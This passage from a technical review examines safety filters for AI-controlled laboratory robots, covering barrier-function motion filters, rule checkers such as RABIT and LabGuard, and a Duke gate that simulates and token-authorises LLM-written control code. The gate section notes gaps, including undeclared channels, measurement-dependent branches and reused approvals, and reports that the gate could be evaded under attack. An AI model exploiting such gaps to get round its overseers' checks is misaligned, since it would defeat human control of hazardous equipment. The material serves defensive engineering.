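At the boundary, h is zero and the only permitted action is full braking. With γ at 2, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s and 0.10 m from the glass must decelerate by at least 0.61 m/s², although it could stop in 3 cm and has 8 cm available. With γ at 5, it could almost keep its speed. An engineer who wants less intervention can raise γ, but the margins for delay and braking have to be right because the arm uses more of them.

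Another common method applies the barrier condition twice. The first application caps the speed at γh, and the second limits the acceleration so that the speed stays under the cap. Morton and Pavone use this "high-order" form for arms that accept motor torques, because torque affects position only through acceleration. But the method does not automatically account for how hard the arm can brake. An arm that follows the cap must decelerate at γ²h. When h is 0.08 m, this is 0.32 m/s² with γ at 2, but 8 m/s² with γ at 10, the value that Morton and Pavone used in their simulations.

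### When the assumptions fail

A wrong model is the mildest failure in many cases, because the error is often bounded. If the gripper can move 0.02 m/s faster than commanded and γ is 2, the arm can end up 1 cm past the boundary (0.02 ÷ 2 = 0.01 m). The usual remedy is to subtract the error from the speed cap. The arm then stops about 1 cm earlier than a perfect one would and can no longer use that centimetre of the bench.

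Published systems make similar allowances. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) shrinks the certified set to account for errors in following a commanded speed. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also allows for such errors, and places the boundary inside the physical wall. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that a filter with a robustness term worked on a humanoid robot that weighed 102 kg but was modeled at 96 kg. All these allowances require a maximum error. Morton and Pavone warn that torque limits can make a safe speed command impossible to follow in fast motion, so an engineer cannot simply reuse a maximum measured during slow motion.

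Missing obstacles are more dangerous, because a margin around a known bottle does not protect one that the cameras did not detect. Laboratories are full of clear glass, which depth cameras often measure badly. *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a vision system for glassware that models each object as larger than it looks. A real robot using the system avoided collisions in 93.3% of trials, or all but about one in 15. The system planned paths around the glass, but a barrier filter using the same map would miss the same obstacles. One remedy is to treat space as occupied until the cameras confirm that it is empty. This can close off much of a crowded fume hood, and it does not help if a camera sees through a flask and records the space as empty.

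Between updates, the arm keeps following its last command. In the door example, holding a speed for a time T multiplies h by 1 − γT. With γ at 2, the arm can therefore cross the boundary in one step if T is more than half a second. A filter that updates every 10 milliseconds is well within this limit.

Moving obstacles require faster map updates. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4 cm between updates if the map refreshes 40 times a second, and 16 cm if it refreshes 10 times a second. "Sampled-data" versions of the method tighten the barrier condition to allow for the largest change that could occur before the next update. Their main drawback is that the robot must keep extra clearance, which the laboratory can reduce by buying faster sensors.

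The filter may also need more braking or speed than the motors can deliver. Morton and Pavone note that adding motor limits to the quadratic program voids the safety guarantee, although the filter often still works. Building the limits into h, as with the braking distance v²/(2a), restores the guarantee for fixed obstacles but makes the arm slow down sooner. No choice of h protects against every moving obstacle, since the base of an arm cannot move out of the way.

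#### Conflicting limits and stuck arms

Two reasonable limits can contradict each other. Suppose the arm is 3 cm from the glass door's boundary, so with γ at 2 it may approach the door at no more than 0.06 m/s. A hand then approaches the arm from behind at 0.5 m/s, and the arm is 10 cm from the hand's boundary. To satisfy the second limit, the arm must move towards the door at 0.30 m/s or faster. No speed satisfies both limits, so the quadratic program has no solution.

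Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the program break a limit in return for a large penalty. The program then always has a solution, but it no longer guarantees any limit it breaks, so it makes sense to decide beforehand which limits to relax first. Here that should probably be the door's limit, because the arm could use some of the 2 cm in front of the glass without touching it. Alternatively, the robot can brake as hard as possible whenever no solution exists. This is a simple form of switching to a fallback controller, and it interrupts the task.

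A filter can also prevent collisions but leave the arm permanently stuck. This can happen when the target is behind a wide centrifuge and the planner always commands motion straight towards the target. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the centrifuge, so the arm slides along the flat front until it is opposite the target. There, the whole command points into the centrifuge, so the filter removes all of it. The arm stops, and slides back to the same point if someone nudges it sideways.

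Mathematicians call such a resting point a stable equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes the problem. The filter computes each correction for the current moment only, so it does not search for a way around. The laboratory can add a timer that detects a lack of progress and requests a new route from the planner, but the arm stays idle until the route arrives.

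### Tests on robot arms

Collision avoidance on a real arm is harder than the door example because every part of the arm has to stay clear. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, solve this by choosing points on the arm's surface so that every part of the surface is within 10 cm of a point, then enlarging every obstacle by 10 cm. If all the points stay out of the enlarged obstacles, the whole arm misses the real ones.

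The method needed 30 points on the Franka FR3, a seven-joint arm. A spacing of 5 cm needed 121 points but recovered 5 cm of clearance. At spacings of 20 cm or more, the enlarged obstacles filled so much of the workspace that the program sometimes had no solution.

The team also needed a smooth h for obstacles of any shape, so the software solves Poisson's equation over the free space and uses the solution as h. The solution is zero at every obstacle's surface and positive and smooth between obstacles. Plain distance to the nearest obstacle isn't smooth, because its gradient is undefined wherever the nearest obstacle changes. Solving the equation took about 2 milliseconds, and the quadratic program took another 3.

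In one test, a person deliberately steered the FR3 towards boxes and spheres. In another, the researchers moved a second arm, with a ball attached, into the FR3's workspace. The barrier function stayed positive at every sample point in the runs that Wilkinson and colleagues show. These are good results, but the obstacles were easy to locate because the team supplied the positions of the fixed ones and the second arm's joint-angle readings gave its position.

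*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) replaced the known positions with laser scanners and depth cameras, and the human driver with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The model had learned to put a banana in a bowl from 430 demonstrations without obstacles. The model produced a short sequence of movements ten times a second, and the filter corrected the commands 150 times a second. In a cluttered scene, the unfiltered arm finished the task but hit several objects, and the filtered arm finished it without a collision. The filtered arm also completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace.

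*VLPSA* includes a hardware demonstration but doesn't report the number of trials, so its simulation results are more informative. Over 1,600 episodes, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Successful episodes took an average of 174 steps with the filter and 161 without it, but these averages exclude episodes in which the arm got stuck.

Overall task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, because collisions had been causing some attempts to fail. But in tasks that varied the object to pick up, the success rate fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. In some of these failures, the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. An older filter, *VLSA* (2025), protects only the gripper and interferes less. With that filter, the robot completed 68.1% of tasks in the same simulations but avoided collisions in only 73.0% of episodes.

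In theory, the filter should prevent all collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to obstacles that the cameras never observed, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and contacts that the simulator registered before the visible surfaces met. When the filter ignored held objects, collision avoidance dropped to 76.7%.

#### Working near people

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to speed and separation monitoring. Here h is the smallest distance predicted between the person and the arm during an emergency stop, minus 25 cm. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, so there is no need to assume that everyone nearby is walking straight at the arm. The filter ran 500 times a second on a UR10e arm, and a camera and a radar sensor tracked the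 person.

In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, a conventional monitoring controller completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place path. One barrier controller completed 994, but it swerved so freely that it reached only 63% of the points on the path and sometimes moved into the operator's space. A second, which limited how far the arm could stray from its path, completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points. The gain over the conventional controller would probably be smaller where people seldom came near the arm.

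On the real arm, h sometimes became negative when the person moved quickly towards it. The arm could not reverse in time and briefly kept moving towards them with too little separation. Parma and colleagues suggest enlarging the 25 cm margin, which would slow the arm more often. Their measurements show that the safety guarantee did not cover a fast-moving person and an arm with limited acceleration, although they still conclude that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety".

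| Experiment | Hardware task | Filter updates per second | Violations on hardware | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, full-body filter | FR3 moves between two points, or avoids a second arm | 50–100 | None in the runs shown | More than 25 crossings in under 4 minutes, with no unfiltered comparison |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, *VLPSA* | FR3 puts a banana in a bowl | 150 | None in the runs shown | 9% more steps, in simulation |
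| Parma and colleagues | UR10e moves objects near a person | 500 | Some, without a total | 789 or 994 laps against 41, in simulation |

Predicting people's movements better can reduce violations. In an experiment with a human operator, *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports an average of 94.3 violations with a plain barrier function and 34.3 when the filter also predicted the hand's motion. When the filter allowed for uncertainty in the prediction, the average fell to 2. The average distance from the hand rose only from 30 to 34 cm.

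Moving hazards remain difficult for safety filters on AI-controlled robots. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a filter that reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, with no clear change in task success. In the same comparison, Morton and Pavone's method had collisions in 49% of episodes, partly because it used a different model of the robot's shape. Computing speed and the number of limits were evidently not the main problem, because in Morton and Pavone's own simulations the method kept an arm within 168 limits at once while updating more than 1,000 times a second.

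### Use in laboratories

None of these hardware experiments took place in a working chemistry or biology laboratory, and there appears to be no published test of a barrier function on an arm in one. In both FR3 projects, which the Dow Chemical Company funded, the arm avoided boxes and balls rather than glassware. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied a barrier-style filter to laboratory tasks, but only in simulation.

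Some laboratory robots already use simpler limits. *WetRobo* (2026), a robot kit for biology laboratories, restricts its arm to a fixed workspace, keeps it out of marked zones and caps how far it can move in one step. These limits are easier to check than a quadratic program, and they may be enough for a slow arm among fixed equipment. Their main drawback is that they slow the arm down. With a fixed cap of 0.05 m/s, an arm would take about 10 seconds to move from 52 cm away from the glass door to 3 cm away. Under the barrier rule, with γ at 2 and a top speed of 0.25 m/s, it would take about 3 seconds.

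A laboratory that uses the barrier filter would still need safety-rated limits beneath it. Parma and colleagues ran their controller in Python on a desktop processor, and the program missed its 2-millisecond deadline about once every eight minutes on average, repeating the previous command each time. One repeated command is harmless at that rate, but ordinary software like this can also crash, and then only the arm's own speed limit and protective stop would remain.

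## Checking each command against rules about the laboratory's state

A command can stay within speed and temperature limits and still be dangerous because of the laboratory's state. An arm moving at 50 mm/s, well below any speed limit, can break the glass door of a balance if the door is closed. A hot plate with a permitted target of 60 °C can overheat an empty vial if its temperature probe hangs in air. Adding bleach to a beaker that already contains hydrochloric acid releases chlorine, even at room temperature and a low pouring speed.

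Software can catch such commands by comparing each one with rules about the laboratory's state. A precondition is a statement that must be true before an action starts, such as "the door is open". A postcondition is a statement that should be true once the action has finished, such as "the arm is inside the device". The tracked state is the software's record of the facts in these statements, including which doors are open, where each vial is and what it contains. The dose-and-heat instruction might need these rules:

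| Action | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm into the dosing device | The device's door is open | The arm is inside the device |
| Put down the vial | The gripper is holding the vial | The gripper is empty, and the vial is in the device |
| Dose 10 mg | The vial is in the device, the arm is outside, and the door is closed | The vial contains 10 mg more powder |
| Heat to 60 °C | The vial is on the hot plate and is not empty | The heater is on |

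Rules like these also enforce the order of steps, without anyone having to list every permitted sequence in advance. For example, the arm cannot enter the device until the door is open, so a program that leaves out the command to open the door fails the check.

### RABIT

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker of this kind for the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The laboratory has a robot arm, a powder-dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a heated shaker and a hot plate. Its researchers, including students, control them with short Python programs. The dosing device's glass door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. If a program leaves a vial in the device, the next one collides with it.

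The hot plate's firmware had a temperature limit, and programmers had added their own checks, such as a maximum dose of 10 mg. But the firmware had no information about other devices, and the programmers' checks were scattered through the code, so the next programmer could easily leave one out.

RABIT sorts equipment into four types. A container holds a substance. A robot arm moves objects. A dosing system adds substances to containers. An action device does something to a container's contents, such as heating, stirring or shaking. A rule for one type applies to every device of that type, so a new hot plate does not need a new set of rules. There are eleven general rules and four for the Hein Lab:

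| Subject | Rules |
|---|---|
| Doors (4 rules) | The arm may not enter a device whose door is closed. A door may not close while the arm is inside. A device with a door may start only when the door is closed. The door must stay closed while the device runs. |
| Arm (2) | The arm may move only to an unoccupied location. It may pick something up only if it is not already holding something. |
| Containers (4) | An action device may run only with a container inside. That container may not be empty. A transfer may begin only if neither container has a stopper. The source must have something in it, and the destination must be empty or partly full. |
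| Settings (1) | A temperature, stirring speed or similar value may not exceed the device's threshold. |
| Hein Lab only (4) | Liquid may enter a container only after solid. A container may enter the centrifuge only if it holds both solid and liquid, only if it has a stopper, and only if the red dot on the centrifuge faces north. |

The team drew these rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's existing programs and conversations with its researchers. When the recordings conflicted with what the researchers said, the team followed the researchers. This was sensible, because a pattern in the recordings may reflect only habit.

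#### How RABIT checks a command

RABIT sits between the Python program and the devices:

1. At the start, it reads the status of every device and stores the result as the current state.
2. It intercepts the program's next command.
3. It compares the command's preconditions with the current state. If any is false, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
4. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, it checks the whole path for collisions. Without a simulator, it checks only that the destination is free.
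5. It uses the postconditions to predict the next state.
6. It sends the command to the device and reads every device's status again.
7. If the reported state differs from the prediction, it assumes that a device has malfunctioned and stops the experiment. Otherwise, the reported state becomes the current state.

If a program omits the command to open the door, step 3 stops the arm before it moves. If the program includes the command but the door jams, step 7 detects that the door is closed when it should be open. Step 7 works only if the device measures the door's position, because a device that repeats its last command would report an open door.

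The Hein Lab asked for an immediate stop after any rule violation. Wattoo and colleagues warn that such a stop can leave an arm holding a volatile substance, so a fallback controller is needed.

### Sixteen harmful changes

The team first broke each rule on purpose, either in simulation or on a testbed with two inexpensive arms and devices made from cardboard or toys. *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page by the university's Systopia research group, describes the testbed's programs. In the simplest program, one arm takes a vial from a rack to the dosing device, then to the shaker, and back to the rack. RABIT detected every deliberate violation, which shows that the team had programmed the rules correctly, but these tests could not show whether the rules covered enough hazards.

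In the next, harder test, a collaborator played an inexperienced programmer and introduced mistakes by adding, deleting or changing a line or two. The collaborator could edit the programs but not touch the equipment. This produced 16 changes that could have caused harm.

RABIT initially detected 8 of the 16 mistakes (50%). After the team repaired it, RABIT detected 12 (75%), and adding the simulator raised the total to 13 (81%). The version that detected 12 caught all six mistakes that could have broken expensive equipment and the one that could have broken glassware. It caught four of the six that could have damaged the platform, walls or vial racks, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals.

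The first result is the best guide to how RABIT would handle unfamiliar mistakes, because the team made its repairs after seeing these 16 mistakes. But that result comes from one person's mistakes on one testbed, and Wattoo and colleagues caution against treating any of the percentages as a detection rate for real laboratories.

RABIT raised no false alarms in testing, although the paper does not report how many harmless commands RABIT checked. False alarms matter because people soon ignore a system that often stops harmless work. Without the simulator, the checks added about 0.03 seconds, or 1.5%. With it, they added about 2 seconds, or 112%, mainly because each collision check opened the simulator's graphical interface. The team planned to bypass the interface in regular use.

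#### What RABIT missed

In one altered program, the collaborator deleted the call that picks up the vial. The arm continued through the experiment with an empty gripper, and RABIT raised no alarm. Swapping the commands that open and close the gripper had the same result. RABIT's rules require the arm to be holding an object before it puts one down, but RABIT couldn't check this because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored the bench.

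Another change sent the second arm towards the vial rack while the first was still above it, and the arms collided. Each arm used its own coordinate system, so RABIT could not directly compare their positions. The team tried converting both to a shared system, but the calculated positions were off by 3 cm on average. A collision check with that error would either miss collisions or need such wide margins that the arms could rarely work near each other.

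The team instead kept the arms apart. In one arrangement, only one arm moves at a time, and RABIT treats the parked arm as a box-shaped obstacle. In the other, a virtual wall gives each arm its own space, so both can move at once. Both arrangements are easy to check, but the first slows the work and the second prevents the arms from sharing a device in the middle of the bench. More precise arms would probably reduce the 3 cm error, which the team attributes partly to the inexpensive hardware.

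A third kind of mistake changed a single coordinate. Lowering a pickup point from 0.10 to 0.08 made the arm drive a vial into the platform and break it. RABIT detected this mistake when the gripper was empty but missed it when the gripper held a vial, because it modelled the arm without a held object. The team corrected this by including the held object in the arm's dimensions.

The testbed's main arm also silently ignored any position it could not reach. Suppose a program sends the arm from A to C through B to avoid a centrifuge. If someone enters an unreachable position for B, the arm skips it and moves straight from A to C, into the centrifuge. RABIT missed this on the testbed, but the simulator detected the collision because it checked the arm's path.

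#### Setting up the rules

A laboratory has to describe its equipment before RABIT can check anything. After half an hour of training, one Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering the devices and one local rule. The developers then spent about four hours debugging the entries before the first experiment could run. One coordinate had the wrong sign, and some formatting errors caused RABIT to misread device information.

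The researcher said they could not have set up RABIT without help, but expected it to be fairly easy to maintain. They tried a series of unsafe commands, including a dose too large for the vial, and RABIT detected them all. They recommended it for training new students and testing new procedures, but wanted it to be more adaptable before using it for complex experiments. For instance, RABIT models every device as a box, although the centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere.

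Seven hours is not long for a laboratory that keeps the same equipment for a year, but it is more of a burden if the equipment changes every week. The team also visited the university's Berlinguette Lab, which works on materials, and found that most of its devices fitted the four types. RABIT would still not protect people near the arms there, because it does not track people. The lab had used safety sensors, but stopped because of malfunctions and the risk of frequent false alarms.

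### Turning written rules into checks

Fifteen rules are few enough to program by hand. Laboratories have many more rules in manuals, hazard statements and operating procedures, but these are sentences written for people, like the tags in the Model Hardware Standard. LabGuard, a system by Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to translate each sentence into a fixed form. Ordinary code then turns the form into a monitor, a small program that checks commands during the run. The language model is used only for the translation, so the monitor always produces the same result for the same command and state.

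One rule in LabGuard forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. Its translation has six parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
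| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Suppose the robot's controller proposes pouring 10 mL of the acid into beaker 4. The monitor checks this command because "pour" is one of the listed actions. It looks up beaker 4, finds that it holds 20 mL of bleach, and finds acid and bleach in a table of incompatible pairs, so LabGuard blocks the command. If beaker 4 holds only water, the pour goes ahead and LabGuard adds the acid to the beaker's record. LabGuard would then block a later command to add bleach to the same beaker.

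LabGuard rejects a translation if a part is missing, if it does not recognise a substance, or if it has no suitable check. A translation can pass these tests and still be wrong. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about formulas for the order and timing of events, which can be valid but not mean what the user intended. If LabGuard's translator left "transfer" off the list above, the form would still be valid, but a pump could move acid into the bleach without triggering the check.

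#### How accurate the translations are

Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, public hazard statements, chemical references and experts, then added paraphrases to bring the total to 812 examples. Five people with backgrounds in chemistry or robotics reviewed each example. To see how well the translator handled unfamiliar writing, the researchers trained it on three kinds of source and tested it on the fourth.

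The translator's F1 score for identifying which actions a rule covers was 79.4 out of 100. This score drops when the translator misses an action or adds one that does not belong. The translator reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. A looser measure gave 36.7, though it can penalise conditions that have the same meaning, such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp". A person should therefore read every translated rule before a laboratory relies on it, which is still less work than writing hundreds of them.

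The monitors did better than these translation scores suggest. In a replay of 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe ones (58.6%). It caught 58.2% with a translator that had not seen the rule's source during training. The translator often only has to identify the right substances and actions, because the ready-made check supplies much of the rest.

With perfect translations, LabGuard would have caught 54 of the 70. The other 16 needed checks that LabGuard does not have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat. The flask reaction discussed earlier could therefore overheat even if LabGuard translated every sentence in the manual correctly. The same scoring also counted 7 catches for a system with no safety layer, so the figure of 41 somewhat overstates the monitors' contribution.

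LabGuard blocked safe commands fairly often, raising seven false alarms in a test with only 30 safe scenarios. It would still have raised four with perfect translations, so the checks themselves also need work. Staff in a busy laboratory might respond to this many false alarms by switching the monitors off.

LabGuard's most prominent result is a reduction in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% of simulated episodes. This result compares a translator before training with one after training, both with monitors running, so it does not measure the benefit of adding LabGuard to an unprotected robot.

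A smaller test, using a simulated pouring task designed to cause unsafe behaviour, is more useful for that question. The complete system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode, counted independently of the safety layer, and raised task success from 10% to 40%. But the filter on the robot's motion reduced violations to 0.9 by itself, the largest improvement from any single component. In ordinary simulated tasks, LabGuard changed or blocked fewer than 0.5% of control steps and did not reduce task success.

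All of this took place in simulation, where the software has exact data on the contents, volume and temperature of every container. Yang and colleagues say the results do not establish safety in a real laboratory, where sensors are noisy and calibration can be wrong.

### Looking before acting

RABIT missed the absent vial because it had no camera. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that carries samples between instruments and inspects the scene before it acts. It has one camera on its base, one on its gripper, and two sensors that measure solvent vapour.

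While the robot drives, the base camera monitors the 70 cm of floor ahead and a gas sensor measures vapour in the air. An image model trained on photographs of the laboratory checks whether anything looks wrong. The robot stops if the model detects a problem or the vapour exceeds a threshold. A second image model then identifies the likely hazard. If the hazard is harmless, such as a spill well away from the robot's path, the robot continues by itself. Otherwise, it sends a person a message with a picture and waits for permission.

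Before handling vials or racks, the robot checks the air, then moves its arm to a fixed position and inspects the target once. The inspection can reveal a knocked-over vial, a missing cap or an object blocking the rack. Inspecting once takes less time than continuous monitoring, but it misses a vial that the robot drops afterward.

Veeramani and colleagues trained the models on 5,003 images and tested each component on three tasks:

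| Task | First image model | Second image model | Gas sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the vial-capping station | 96.7% correct | 90.4% | 88% |
| Pick up a rack of vials | 96% | 90.2% | 90% |
| Place a rack in a liquid dispenser | 92% | 98% | 90% |

The second model needed training on local images. Without it, the model was correct in only 63%, 40% and 48% of trials on the three tasks. The first model mostly failed on small transparent objects and on an uncapped vial in the far corner of a rack. The gas sensor often read below its threshold of 2.5 parts per million when isopropanol was exposed, and it was less effective for open vials than for spills.

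The researchers next tried different combinations of sensors in 54 runs. Errors with single sensors were mainly missed hazards, while pairs missed fewer but stopped the robot unnecessarily. With all the sensors, the system made the right decision in every scenario.

In the final test, the robot performed each task ten times with a hazard and ten times without one. It made no errors in these 60 runs with PREVENT, but failed all 30 hazardous runs without it. This is a strong result for the hazards tested, but with zero misses in 30 hazardous runs, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. The researchers also staged the hazards, using the same kinds of spills, gloves and broken glass as in the training images.

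The second image model runs only after the first image model or, while the robot is driving, the gas sensor has detected something wrong. It can cancel a false alarm, but it cannot catch a hazard that both the first model and the gas sensor missed. This gap did not show up in the 30 runs. Clear broken glass gives off no vapour, so the first image model is the only protection against it, and small transparent objects are among that model's main weaknesses.

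In safe runs, the checks made driving take 7.6% longer, picking up a rack 15.3% longer and placing one 56.8% longer (212 seconds instead of 135). Runs with a hazard took between three and nine minutes on average, including the wait for a person. The delay is worth accepting if it prevents a broken instrument, but a laboratory that runs overnight would need someone on call. Veeramani and colleagues say the models need further training before they can be used for other tasks.

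### When the record is wrong

The three systems depend on different information, so they fail in different circumstances.

| System | Source of its information | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| RABIT | Status reports from devices, and the predicted effects of commands | A vial missing from a gripper that has no sensor |
| LabGuard | A simulator's exact record of every container | In a real laboratory, bleach in a beaker recorded as empty |
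| PREVENT | Cameras and gas sensors | The wrong clear liquid in a correctly placed, capped vial |

A correct rule still permits harm if the recorded state is wrong, and the check can miss a larger share of dangerous commands than the record's error rate suggests. Suppose the record is wrong for one beaker in 200, and the planner uses the same record to avoid dangerous mixtures. The planner will rarely propose pouring acid into a beaker recorded as containing bleach, so most of the dangerous pours it proposes will be into beakers with wrong records, and the check will approve those too. The check still helps when the planner has the right information and acts badly anyway, as models often did in Alt's benchmark.

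Many errors enter the record before the first command. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) lists plates in the wrong slot, missing reservoirs and the wrong pipette tips among common setup mistakes. Some machines photograph the deck, the surface that holds the plates, and compare the photo with a reference image. But one such product, Tecan's DeckCheck, cannot flag a plate turned by 180 degrees. On a 96-well plate, this rotation puts well H12 where A1 should be, so the record is wrong for every well even though the plate is in the right slot.

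One remedy is to make a person responsible for the starting state. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a remote AI agent proposes the chemistry, and a named technician certifies that the physical deck is correct. This division of work is reasonable because the agent cannot see the deck, but people also miss things, as the expert in the AutoLabs tests did.

The record can also become inaccurate during a run. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that some physical failures do not appear in a liquid-handling robot's own log. For example, a pipette may draw in air while the log shows a normal transfer. *UniLabOS* (2025), an operating system for automated laboratories, tries to keep the record accurate by linking each change in a material's recorded location to a check of the physical movement. It claims that this keeps the record and the laboratory strictly synchronised, but that can be true only of what the devices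 measure. A pump may confirm that its plunger moved 10 mL without detecting a loose tube.

Cameras and instruments can fill some of these gaps. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a system that builds its initial record from depth-camera images instead of a manually entered layout. It updates the record after each action, using readings from a balance and a pH meter when it adjusts a solution's acidity. This would help with a misplaced beaker, though depth cameras have trouble with clear glass here, as they do in collision avoidance.

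A conservative checker should also distinguish "the door is closed" from "there is no recent reading from the door". In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose marking missing and out-of-date readings explicitly. An out-of-date reading would then restrict the system to taking measurements, prompt a request for human confirmation, or start a safe shutdown. They have not yet completed systematic hardware and safety tests. A precondition such as "the door is open" can easily be changed to "a sensor has reported the door open within the last second". However, a faulty sensor will then block safe work until someone repairs it.

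For the most dangerous steps, the laboratory can add a measurement that does not depend on the record. Before pouring acid into a beaker recorded as empty, the robot could weigh the beaker. If the beaker should weigh 50 g when empty and the balance reads 70 g, something is in it, and the robot should not pour. The balance cannot distinguish bleach from water, but either one would show that the record is wrong.

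## Simulating and authorising AI-written programs before they run

RABIT checks each command just before it runs. If the fortieth command in a program is unsafe, RABIT can stop it, but the first 39 have already run and the flask may be half full. To avoid this, a laboratory can check the whole program before any of it reaches the equipment:

1. Isolate the program on a computer that cannot control the equipment.
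2. Simulate the program there, and record every operation it would send to the hardware.
3. Compare each operation with the limits for that device.
4. Authorise that exact program.
5. Execute the program.
6. Use sensors to confirm that the result is the expected one.

If the fortieth command sets a heater to 90 °C when its limit is 70 °C, step 3 catches the error while the flask is still empty. Any edit the AI planner makes after step 4, even to fix a typing error, cancels the permission, and the program has to go through the checks again.

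### A gate for a trapped-ion experiment

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi et al., 2026) describes a working gate of this kind at Duke University. The apparatus uses electric fields to hold a calcium ion and a charged molecule in a vacuum chamber, where lasers cool and measure them. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Python programs that control the lasers, voltages and timing signals.

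The agent has no direct connection to the apparatus. It sends every request to a separate program, the safety filter, which forwards the request only if it comes with a valid token, or digital permit. When the agent submits a new program, the filter first scans the code for forbidden operations. It then runs the program on another computer, with software models in place of the real devices, and records line by line every frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse the program would send. The filter compares each value with the limits the operator has set for that device and blocks the whole program if any value is outside them.

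If every value is acceptable, the filter issues a token that works once, for that request only. This prevents the agent from getting permission for a harmless program and using it to run another. The filter also stores approved programs and issues a new token for an identical copy without repeating the simulation. This saves time, but a program approved under old limits can still receive a token after the limits change.

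The Duke filter makes these decisions without a language model, so it always gives the same program the same answer under the same limits. It approved all 631 realistic calibration programs used to check for false alarms. LabGuard raised false alarms much more often, but its task was harder because it started from rules written for people. The Duke filter is meant for an agent that makes mistakes, not a malicious one. When Wang and colleagues deliberately attacked it, it enforced its configured limits but could be evaded.

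The limits apply to one device at a time unless the operator adds a combined limit. For example, several channels feeding the same laser beam may each be at an acceptable power but together exceed a safe total. The flask reaction's limit on temperature and accumulation together is another example of a combined limit.

#### Unlisted and withheld equipment

The paper gives two accounts of what happens when a program uses a device with no limits set. According to its description of the filter, the program is blocked and sent to a person for review, but according to its table of the filter's boundaries, commands to an undeclared channel pass. This matters because a newly installed device is the one most likely to lack limits. A laboratory that adopts the design should send a harmless command to an unlisted device and confirm that the filter refuses it.

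Some actions always need a token from a person. These include actions that could cause irreversible damage, switching off the field that holds the ions (which loses them), and using instruments that the simulator cannot model, such as the waveform generator that drives a magnetic coil. A person can issue a token for a set number of uses and revoke it later. This saves time on repeated adjustments but gives the operator fewer chances to notice that something has changed.

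The Duke team withholds two devices from the agent. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the chamber. The filter rejects any program that contains a command to this valve. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply, and the agent has no interface to it. The oven has the stronger protection because it does not depend on the filter working, but a person has to reload the trap whenever the ions escape.

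Within these restrictions, the agent built a five-stage calibration procedure with little help. It also reduced magnetic interference from the mains supply, but the operator repeatedly had to redirect it when its approach stopped working. The filter checks whether a program could exceed a hardware limit, not whether the experiment makes sense, so it could not have helped with this problem.

### Programs that depend on measurements

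When a simulated program reads a sensor, the simulator has to supply a value. At Duke, the simulated photon counter always returns zero. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if the counter detects more than ten photons, double the laser power". The simulation never doubles the power, so the doubled value is not in the record and the filter cannot compare it with the limit. On the real apparatus, the counter might detect 15 photons, and the program would then double the power.

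Simulating every possible outcome soon becomes impractical. A program with 20 measurements, each with two possible outcomes, has about a million paths (2²⁰). A loop that repeats until a measurement reaches a target may have no fixed number of paths, and no general method can determine whether every such loop will end.

Wang and colleagues therefore vouch only for programs whose hardware operations do not depend on measurements. The filter rejects the branching programs it recognises but can miss some. This restriction did not affect their calibrations, which scan through settings chosen in advance. The agent can still respond to a result by reading the data after a run and writing a new program, which goes through the filter. This is too slow for corrections that the apparatus must make in nanoseconds.

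Chemistry programs often depend on measurements. For example, a program might add 1 mL of base at a time until the pH reaches 7. If the simulated probe always reads 7, the program adds no base in simulation. On the bench, a faulty probe could keep reading 4 while the pump empties the bottle into the flask.

Limiting the number of times a loop can repeat solves much of this problem. If the program can repeat the addition at most ten times, it adds no more than 10 mL whatever the probe reads, and the checker only has to confirm that any volume up to 10 mL is safe. The checker can treat other branches similarly, by assuming that any of them could run. This conservative approach may reject a program because of a command that would never have run. The pump's own controller should also cap the total volume, in case the checker is wrong about a loop.

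### Simulating from the laboratory's current state

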